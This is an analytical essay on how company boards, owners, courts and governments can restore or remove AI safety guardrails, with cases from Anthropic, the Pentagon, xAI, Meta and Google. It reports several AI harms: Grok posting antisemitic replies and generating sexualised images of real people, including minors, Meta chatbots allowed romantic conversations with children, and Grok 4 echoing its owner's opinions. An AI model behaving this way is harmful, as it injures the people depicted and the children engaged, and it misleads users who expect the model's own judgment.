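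Reinstating the 2024 wording would not be enough, because Anthropic no longer writes lists of required safeguards for future levels of capability. The directors could more simply take the duty in the first row of the table above and delete the condition that Anthropic must be ahead. Anthropic would then have to hold back any highly capable model until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. To cover biological weapons again, the directors would need to add a lower threshold. They would also have to decide who judges the argument, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge it now.

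The directors would have a reasonable chance of learning about a breach. Employees can report breaches of the RSP anonymously. Management must update the board quarterly on these reports and promptly tell it about any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures.

But a later board could remove the promise by the same ordinary vote. If the four directors had passed it alone, one of them changing sides would be enough to remove it, unless the LTBT replaced that director first. The staggered terms due to begin after most founders have left would probably make the board slower to restore or remove the promise.

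| Where the promise is written | Who could remove it |
|---|---|
| The RSP | A majority of the directors, after consulting the LTBT |
| A contract that gives the LTBT a veto | The directors and the trustees together |
| The company's charter | The board and the shareholders, including most of the founders |
| A contract with an outside party | Both parties |
| A law | The legislature |

A veto for the LTBT would protect the promise from a chief executive who had won over the board, but it would offer less protection if the trustees agreed with him.

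A charter clause would offer stronger protection because either the founders or the LTBT's four directors could block its repeal. The founders could vote against the repeal with their majority of the general vote, and the directors could refuse to propose it. But the directors would also need the founders' support to adopt the clause.

Mistakes in a charter clause would be hard to correct. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July because the threshold had proved difficult to define. If the definition had been in the charter, each revision would have needed a shareholder vote. The charter could avoid this by containing only the duty to pause and leaving the technical definitions to a policy that the LTBT had to approve.

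A contract with rivals would address Anthropic's worry about pausing alone, but competitors that agree to slow their work risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei has acknowledged that American companies would need a government exemption before they could agree on limits, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

Only a law could bind Anthropic's rivals without their consent. In November 2026 Amodei called for legislation that would block training or deployment when models reach certain capabilities "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Such a law would impose on every developer much the same rule that Anthropic had applied to itself until February. His proposal is consistent with Anthropic's claim that it objected to making the promise alone, not to the rule itself.

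### What Anthropic has done since

Anthropic has delayed releases or paused work several times without being obliged to. Amodei says the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He thinks Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead by waiting. After disclosing the three hacks in July, Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

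In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that the industry must slow its progress so that safety work can keep up. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, limits on the pace of development agreed among democratic countries, and talks with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to only the first of these on its own. The evaluators would have desks, company computers and direct access to employees, and could publish findings that Anthropic disliked. Infobae observed that this lets others check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow it down. According to thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, AI companies have not in practice given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets.

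Anthropic went further in the second essay, published on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

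Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and training its most sensitive models on more secure computers. The delay was more than a gesture because the company gave up staff time as well as weeks. Amodei estimates that American developers are usually six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

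The timing probably reduced the release pause's cost to Anthropic. Its *Announcements* page shows that it had released two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, so customers had new products before the company announced the pause. Investors did not punish the company on the day of the announcement, when its shares rose 15.9%, although other news may have moved the price.

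The November delay resembles the pause Anthropic had promised, because the company raised its safety standards and put off training until it could meet them. But management set the standards and can decide that the company has met them. Amodei described the measures as voluntary "first steps" that Anthropic hopes to formalise over time. Neither WPXI nor Scripps News reports a vote by the directors.

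Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February, and neither essay restored it. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that if Anthropic stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". Thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would recognise that he was wrong.

Directors could fairly easily turn some of the November measures into duties. They could add the 14-day wait to the RSP by an ordinary vote, or have management describe it in the next Risk Report as a safeguard already in place. The second option would be weaker, because Anthropic could still drop the wait if it disclosed the change, usually in a later report.

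## The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic lift its usage limits

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's promise to pause ended, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop two more guardrails, both limits on how the US military could use its AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused. Its directors can restore the promise to pause with a vote, but a company that has agreed in a contract to remove a limit on a customer's conduct usually needs the customer's agreement to restore it.

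### The demand and the refusal

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. It decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. With those limits in force, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

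That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department wanted Anthropic to remove every usage limit and accept "all lawful uses". In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put a clause to that effect in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept the two prohibitions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating for the department. Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough to carry out autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it argued that AI allows things that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

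At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defense work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. On 26 February, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

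At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Michael, who had written the assessment calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

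### Who spoke for Anthropic

According to the court, Amodei handled the emails, attended the meeting with the head of policy, Sarah Heck, and issued the company's refusal. Two other executives supplied technical evidence. The order describes no board vote and no advice from the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects most of Anthropic's directors. But the judge was deciding whether the government had acted lawfully, so she had no reason to ask how Anthropic reached its position.

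Amodei is a director as well as chief executive, but his statement is not evidence of a board decision. The board may have approved the refusal in advance or left the decision to him. The directors elected by the LTBT were not yet a majority in February, so at a full meeting they could not have overruled him without other directors' votes if he had wanted to accept the Pentagon's demand.

The board could lawfully have supported the refusal even at a high financial cost. Anthropic argued that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and directors of a public benefit corporation may accept lower profits for such a purpose. Under the same law, they could probably also have defended agreeing to the Pentagon's demand.

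### Two laws and two results

The government designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Risk the law covers | Sabotage or subversion of a system by an "adversary" | Acts by "any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology |
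| Latest ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Retaliation for Anthropic's public statements? | Yes | No |

Lin (2026), the judge in San Francisco, suspended Trump's and Hegseth's measures in March but left the department free to use other suppliers. In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The section 3252 designation rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude during military operations, but the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model on the department's systems. The government also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic.

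The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this argument because the hostile measures came the day after Amodei's public statement and both announcements attacked the company's rhetoric. She entered final judgment and vacated the designation, according to Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker.

A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". But under section 4713, the judges considered "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorized. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to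 Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the record included refusals involving threat assessments and intercepted material describing violence.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

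The majority's reading matters more to directors than the disagreement about motive. If it stands, a company can lose defense work without deceiving anyone or criticizing the government. An openly stated guardrail can be enough if officials reasonably think it might stop the software from doing a lawful job. Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports the company's argument that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

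On 18 November the government urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear Anthropic's case, arguing that it raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

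Meanwhile the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The appeals court's ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government, where relations have been warmer. In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for finding security flaws. News reports cited in the August order said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos.

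### Pressure from a customer with public power

Anthropic's trust and special shares determine who can elect and remove directors, which offers some protection from investors who want a guardrail removed. The government had no vote at Anthropic, but it could still put pressure on any board by making the guardrail expensive for the company to keep.

Anthropic could have given up the two-year, $200 million contract fairly easily, but it told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Taken literally, Hegseth's order would also have stopped any cloud company with military contracts from hosting Claude for ordinary customers.

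Directors have little defense against this kind of pressure except a lawsuit, which Anthropic could afford. It won temporary protection from most of the measures within three weeks of suing, but the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing military technology during an active conflict. A smaller developer might have run out of money or given up before any final ruling.

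The Defense Production Act would have been a more direct threat. If Hegseth had invoked it and the courts had let him remove the limits, the directors' views would no longer have mattered. He never invoked it, so nobody knows whether the Act would have allowed that.

### Whether company directors should have a say

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives," should decide what the armed forces do. Voters cannot remove Anthropic's directors, and the directors do not see most of the intelligence behind a military decision. If the few companies with the best models all imposed the same limit, they would in effect be making defense policy.

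There is also a practical worry that software might refuse an order. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The court found that this came from an offer to allow exceptions, and it found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. Still, a commander would reasonably object to waiting for a supplier to approve an exception. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) made the broader case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thought the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

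Anthropic replied that it did not want to make military decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Amodei saying that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, but Anthropic did not act to stop it, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

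The democratic argument is convincing about how the military uses equipment it has bought, but less convincing as a reason to punish a company for declining to sell on certain terms, since the department could buy from someone else. A clause allowing "all lawful uses" lets the executive do anything the law fails to prohibit, and Anthropic thinks the law has large gaps on mass surveillance with AI. Congress, which is also part of elected government, could close those gaps for every supplier at once. That would be better protection than a limit in one company's terms, which the company's next chief executive might trade away.

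### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites a leaked memo in which Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" reportedly agreed between OpenAI and the department was "safety theater". OpenAI had just won a customer that Anthropic had lost, so his description is weak evidence of what the agreement does. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic's position.

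OpenAI's directors' control over such a layer would depend on where it runs and what the contract says. If OpenAI runs it on its own servers, the directors could order management to tighten it, though that might breach a promise to permit all lawful uses. If it runs inside the department's systems, they would need the department's help, as Anthropic's directors would.

Choosing safeguards for military use seems to be a safety action that needs the approval of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose members could not consider the Pentagon contract's value to shareholders. The Not For Private Gain campaign asked OpenAI whether the committee had any say in the contract, so the campaign evidently did not know in September 2026.

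### Getting a limit back

Suppose Amodei had agreed to the Pentagon's demand on 27 February, and the directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who became a majority in April, had then voted to restore the ban on autonomous weapons. Their order to management would have been valid, but management could not have carried it out alone.

| What Anthropic had given up | Could directors restore it alone? | What would depend on the customer |
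|---|---|---|
| A limit in a draft contract that nobody had signed | Yes | Whether it still wants the contract |
| A ban in a signed defense contract | Not while the contract lasts | Consent to an amendment |
| A refusal trained into a model already on military systems | No | Whether to replace the model |
| The same refusal in a future model | Yes, unless a contract forbids it | Whether to accept the model after testing it |
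| A filter on Anthropic's own commercial service | Yes, unless a contract forbids it | Usually nothing |

The directors' main leverage would be over future models. Anthropic cannot update Claude on the department's systems like ordinary software; it has to train a replacement, which the department tests before accepting. If no contract promised newer versions, Anthropic could withhold them until the ban was restored. The department would keep a working model without the ban, but that model would gradually fall behind rival models. Alternatively, the directors could offer a new model that refused to control autonomous weapons, but under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the department could treat that refusal as a reason to exclude the company.

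Even if the ban were restored to the contract, Anthropic could not see whether the department obeyed it, because the company has no access to the department's prompts. The version of Claude built for national security work scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor that produces them cannot block anything. To find out whether the ban worked, directors would need a right to audit the department's use, and the department would also have to agree to that.

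## Companies under one controlling owner: xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind

The Pentagon had to pressure Anthropic from outside, whereas at xAI and Meta the person who runs the company also holds most of the votes.

A controlling owner is a shareholder with enough votes to choose most of the directors. The directors can still validly order management to restore a guardrail, but the owner can replace them with people who will withdraw the order. After selling shares to the public, founders usually keep this control by holding a special class of shares with ten votes each. Anthropic's founders also have extra votes, but the votes are shared among seven people and don't count in elections for most board seats.

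| Company | Who controls it | Share of votes | Can the board dismiss the chief executive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | About 82% | No |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% | Yes, but he could then replace the directors |
| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | Just over half | Yes, but the two founders could then replace the directors |

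Google DeepMind differs from the other two because its single owner is a company, Alphabet. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not a controlling shareholder, so the company's directors could dismiss him if its founders agreed or did not intervene.

### How xAI lost its public purpose

Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023. He registered it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its effect on society and the environment every year and to publish a report.

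xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation on 9 May 2024 without announcing it. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports that CNBC found the change in state records. A year later, xAI's lawyers were still describing it in court as a benefit corporation, apparently unaware of the change.

Musk controlled xAI before and after the change, so it did not affect who would win a vote. But the directors no longer had to consider the public in addition to investors, and the yearly assessment ended. That assessment might have been vague, but it would have required someone outside the company to look at what Grok was doing.

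xAI then took over X, Musk's social network, in March 2025. SpaceX, his rocket company, took over xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary version of its share prospectus. Both Grok episodes described below happened before that date. SpaceX's directors inherited the investigations but had no authority over Grok when the trouble began.

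### What SpaceX's directors can do

SpaceX shares began trading on 12 June 2026 (Gioino, 2026). Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each, and Class B shares have ten. According to the prospectus, Musk would hold 82.4% of the votes after the listing, or 82.3% if the banks running the sale bought all the extra shares offered to them. Nearly all of those votes come from his Class B shares.

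SpaceX's Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up. The board has nine members, according to *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* (Wang, 2026), so the Class B holders elect five. All shareholders together elect the other four, and Musk has most of those votes too. Fortune (2026) concluded that he could "elect or eject a majority of the board outright".

If five directors voted to switch off a Grok feature that Musk wanted to keep, their order would be valid unless SpaceX's charter or bylaws required a larger majority. But if he ignored it, they could not dismiss him. Under the charter, only the Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and he owns most of the Class B shares, so his removal would require his own vote.

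Musk can replace the directors in the five Class B seats, who are a majority of SpaceX's nine-member board. This limits the board much more than anything at OpenAI or Anthropic does. SpaceX's directors could perhaps dismiss the manager in charge of Grok, or tell an engineer to turn the feature off, but the engineer would then have to choose between obeying the board and obeying Musk. To get his way, Musk would only need to fill the Class B seats with people who agreed with him, whatever the other four directors thought.

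Musk may never face such a vote. SpaceX qualifies for the same stock exchange exemption as Anthropic, so it does not need a majority of independent directors. SpaceX told investors that it would not have a fully independent committee to nominate directors either. It also warned that some directors might have conflicts of interest because they work for Musk's other businesses or sit on their boards.

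Shareholders other than Musk can hardly put a safety question to a vote. To make a proposal, they need 3% of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, and must have held them for at least six months. They must also seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Since they have less than 18% together, anyone proposing a new limit on Grok would have to ask Musk to vote for it.

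Musk's control could still end. A Class B share usually becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it, and if Musk disposed of enough of his Class B shares, another Class B holder could gain control. Any safeguard that existed only because Musk wanted it would then depend on that holder.

### Grok's instructions in July 2025

A chatbot follows a system prompt, a set of written instructions that its developer adds to whatever the user types. The developer can change this prompt in minutes without retraining the model, so loosening or restoring a guardrail in the prompt is almost as easy as doing so in a filter.

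Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. Musk wanted a less "woke" chatbot, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). On Tuesday 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic replies on X, sometimes when users had not asked about such topics.

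| Date in July 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4–6 | xAI adds the "politically incorrect" instruction |
| 7, about 11 p.m. Pacific time | A further update goes live, which xAI later blames |
| 8 | Grok posts the antisemitic replies; xAI removes the instruction and, that evening, pauses Grok's replies |
| 9 | Musk writes that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and that xAI is dealing with the problem |

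Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) connects Grok's behavior with the weekend instruction. In a later apology, described in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed the 7 July update for bringing outdated code back into use. According to The Decoder, xAI said this code contained old instructions that made Grok copy the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones. The two explanations overlap because the old instructions also told Grok not to fear being politically incorrect. They differ on whether someone made a technical mistake, as xAI says, or xAI deliberately loosened a guardrail and the effect went further than it wanted.

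xAI acted within a day of the update it blamed, or two to four days after the weekend change. It removed the old code, rebuilt the system around it and promised to publish the new prompt. It also said it was blocking hate speech before Grok could post it. No regulator or court had time to order any of this. The pressure came from people who could see the posts.

The failure was public, which probably explains much of the speed. Grok posted its replies on a network that Musk owns and uses constantly, so he did not need a report from management to learn of the problem. At the imaginary Larkfield, the dangerous answers went to users privately, so a controlling owner would not have helped the directors find out sooner.

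xAI did not say who had approved the weekend instruction or who had ordered its removal, and its public explanation described no decision by directors. Musk's comment on 9 July shows that he was following the repair, which makes it likely that he approved it, but not that he gave the order. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, resigned the same day without saying whether Grok had anything to do with it.

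xAI later reversed part of the repair. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reported that the published instructions for Grok 4, a newer model, again told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI may have judged the sentence harmless once the faulty code was gone, and it could have been right, since the same words can have different effects in a different prompt. But xAI's management did not need anyone else's approval to put the sentence back.

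xAI had meanwhile found another fault. When Grok 4 had to give an opinion, it sometimes tried to work out what Musk might have said and sided with him. xAI changed the prompt so that Grok would rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This was a sensible guardrail for a chatbot whose owner is also a political figure, but he can have it removed whenever he likes.

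### Sexualised images in early 2026

The second episode began around the end of 2025, when people on X started asking Grok to alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Some of the pictures showed minors, and some put people in degrading poses. One group of researchers estimated there were about 3 million sexualised images, according to Satter, Wang and Dastin.

The guardrail xAI had loosened this time is harder to identify. In July it had added a sentence that anyone could read, but now it had released an image tool with too few limits and marketed permissiveness as a feature. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes the company's description of a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice, both designed to give less reserved answers. An owner who wants such modes has less reason to treat offensive results as a malfunction.

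xAI brought in limits in stages. On 9 January it restricted image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make the pictures but left the rest free to continue. On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok's account from putting real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. It also said that it would block such images in places where they were illegal. By then the practice had gone on for about two weeks, many times longer than the July episode.

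There was much more pressure before these limits than there had been in July. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January, the day of X's announcement. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) quotes him calling Grok's role "shocking" and urging immediate action. US lawmakers demanded that Apple and Google remove Grok and X from their app stores. SpaceX later acknowledged in its prospectus that losing access to an app store could seriously limit its ability to distribute its apps, and that it had already lost access to certain markets.

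Around then, Musk denied knowing of even one nude picture of a minor that Grok had produced. Even if he was right, the complaint was also about adults, and about minors in underwear or swimwear. Because Musk controlled xAI, directors who thought he had misunderstood the problem would have had to persuade him, whereas directors of another company could try to persuade a majority of the board.

xAI and X announced the limits as companies. They named nobody who had ordered them and mentioned no vote by directors. So it is possible that Musk resisted the limits until the pressure grew too strong, or that he wanted them at once and the engineers needed two weeks. The decision to begin with paying subscribers fits the first explanation slightly better, because a company that wanted the pictures to stop could have switched the tool off for everyone while it worked on a filter.

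The new limits also worked less well than xAI's announcement suggested. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards found that it still sometimes produced sexualised images, even when told that the person pictured had not consented. Investigations continued in Canada, Britain, Brazil and elsewhere, and in February the Irish data protection regulator opened a large inquiry into Grok's use of personal data, including children's. The US Federal Trade Commission was already examining how several companies, including Meta, assess the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers.

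### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive. Like Musk, he owes his majority to shares with ten votes each.

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal document, more than 200 pages long, that set out what Meta's chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

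Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said it had removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them, and called them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. Several departments had approved the text, so the mistake was not one employee's alone. The reviewers either missed an obvious problem or thought the passages were acceptable.

Meta corrected the text before the story appeared, within days or at most a couple of weeks of the first question. Changing how its chatbots behaved took longer. At the end of August, after Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry, Meta said it was training them not to flirt with teenagers or talk to them about suicide and self-harm. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version with parental controls.

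Reuters named staff in its account of the approval and described no decision by the board. There is more evidence about Zuckerberg's part. In a lawsuit over child safety, New Mexico's attorney general filed internal Meta messages. In them, an employee said staff had pushed hard for parental controls on the chatbots, but managers had refused, citing a decision by "Mark". Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively. If the message is accurate, Zuckerberg rejected this guardrail, and he is the one person at Meta whom the directors cannot effectively overrule.

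The directors might not have needed to overrule him. They could have asked to see the rules, and a board that objected in private might have persuaded him to change them before a journalist did. Their duty to shareholders would also have given them a reason to object, since chatbots that flirt with children invite lawsuits and regulation. No public evidence shows that the directors asked to see the rules or that anyone told them what the rules said.

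News outlets reported a child-safety settlement by Meta in August 2026. If Meta promised to change how its products treat children, Zuckerberg would need the agreement of the other side or a court to go back on that promise, which he would not need to reverse a company policy. If Meta agreed only to pay money, he and his managers could still loosen the rules for chatbots by an ordinary decision.

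### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google bought DeepMind, a London research laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders worried about who would control very powerful AI, and they reportedly made Google agree not to let the military use their technology. They then spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed a legal structure like those some nonprofits use, arguing that no single company should control such AI. Google rejected the proposal and ended the talks that year.

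DeepMind's founders wanted an arrangement like OpenAI's, but they asked for it after selling the laboratory to Google. Google was already paying for DeepMind's research, so the founders had little to offer in exchange except their willingness to stay. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust while they still controlled the company and could make investors accept it.

Google kept oversight of DeepMind's work, and a review council made up mostly of senior Google executives would examine sensitive projects. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group to form Google DeepMind. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis is chief executive of the merged division, which has no independent board that could restore a guardrail against Google's wishes.

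### Google's pledge on weapons

In June 2018, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It did so after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage.

The promise did not rule out all military business. In May 2024 nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations, Time magazine reported. Google removed the list instead. On 4 February 2025 Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced new principles in which Google promised human oversight and respect for international law but no longer excluded weapons. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments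 sharing democratic values should work together on national security.

Their argument is partly persuasive, because a democratic government will probably buy military AI from somebody, and a careful supplier may be better than a careless one. But it does not explain why Google needed to drop the whole list, since a narrower promise, such as the ban on fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic later defended, would have left room for most defense work.

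The announcement mentioned no decision by Alphabet's directors. Shareholders had no vote because the pledge was company policy, not part of Alphabet's charter. Alphabet's board could restore the list by a simple majority and order Pichai to apply it. Shareholders could propose the same thing at an annual meeting, but the proposal would fail if Page and Brin both voted against it, even if every other shareholder supported it.

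If the board restored the old pledge, Google would still have to complete, renegotiate or break any military contracts it has signed since February 2025 that the pledge would have forbidden. Each such contract makes the pledge more expensive to restore, so directors who disliked its removal had a much easier choice in the first weeks than they would have now.

### Whether one owner is better than a divided board

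One controlling owner can act much faster than a board. xAI paused Grok less than a day after the update it blamed for Grok's behavior, while Larkfield's directors needed two weeks to get a filter restored. Musk did not have to assemble a majority, give notice of a meeting or worry that investors would vote him out, and no rival faction could delay the repair by refusing to attend.

A controlling owner can also protect an expensive safeguard from other investors. If Zuckerberg decided to keep teenagers off Meta's chatbots permanently, shareholders who wanted the revenue could complain or sell their shares, but they could not replace him. Shareholders could not replace OpenAI's board in 2023 either, but it reversed its firing of Sam Altman within days because the staff and Microsoft opposed it. An owner who is also the chief executive has more influence over the staff, though employees can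 still leave.

These advantages depend on the owner wanting the safeguard. Musk's power was the same in July 2025 and January 2026, but xAI needed less than a day the first time and about two weeks the second. The July failure embarrassed him and served no purpose, while the image tool was a product people were using. Most disputes about guardrails resemble the second case, since companies usually loosen them to gain something.

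A controlling owner can also remove safeguards as quickly as restore them. xAI put the "politically incorrect" instruction back as easily as it had taken it out, and Google dropped a pledge nearly seven years old in a single announcement. A divided board would have been slower to restore these limits, but it might also have been slower to remove them. Quick decisions are useful for a filter, which takes minutes to switch back on. Having someone who can refuse beforehand matters more when a company plans to release model weights or sign a weapons contract, because it cannot fully undo either decision.

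A controlling owner could keep the power to tighten a guardrail alone while giving independent directors a veto over loosening one. Musk or Zuckerberg could write this veto into his company's charter, along with a rule that the owner can't replace those directors at will. In an emergency, the owner could still pause a chatbot within hours. But he would give up final control over his own products, which Google refused to do for DeepMind.

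## Who outside the company can make directors act

Shareholders, attorneys general and regulators may be able to hold directors accountable for letting a guardrail lapse, or an owner for overruling the directors. They can try to force those responsible to restore the guardrail, disclose that it is gone, or pay for the harm. Most of their powers lead to disclosure or payment, and few would work within the two weeks that the directors of the imaginary company Larkfield needed.

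### Shareholders and the duty of oversight

Directors can breach their fiduciary duty by failing to oversee the company, as well as by making a disloyal decision. The rule is named after Caremark, an American health-care company that paid about $250 million after a criminal investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for not stopping the payments to doctors. In 1996 a Delaware judge approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that a board must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law.

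A shareholder who brings a Caremark claim has to prove that the directors made no real effort to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or that they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. Carelessness is not enough, because the directors must have known they were failing in their duty. The judge in the original Caremark case called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, and courts dismiss most of these claims early.

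In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue directors for failing to oversee safety. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had seen positive tests for the bacteria, but the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require management to report on it. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that its managers looked after safety. The court replied that the board had to make its own effort to oversee the risk that mattered most to the business. The case later settled for $60 million.

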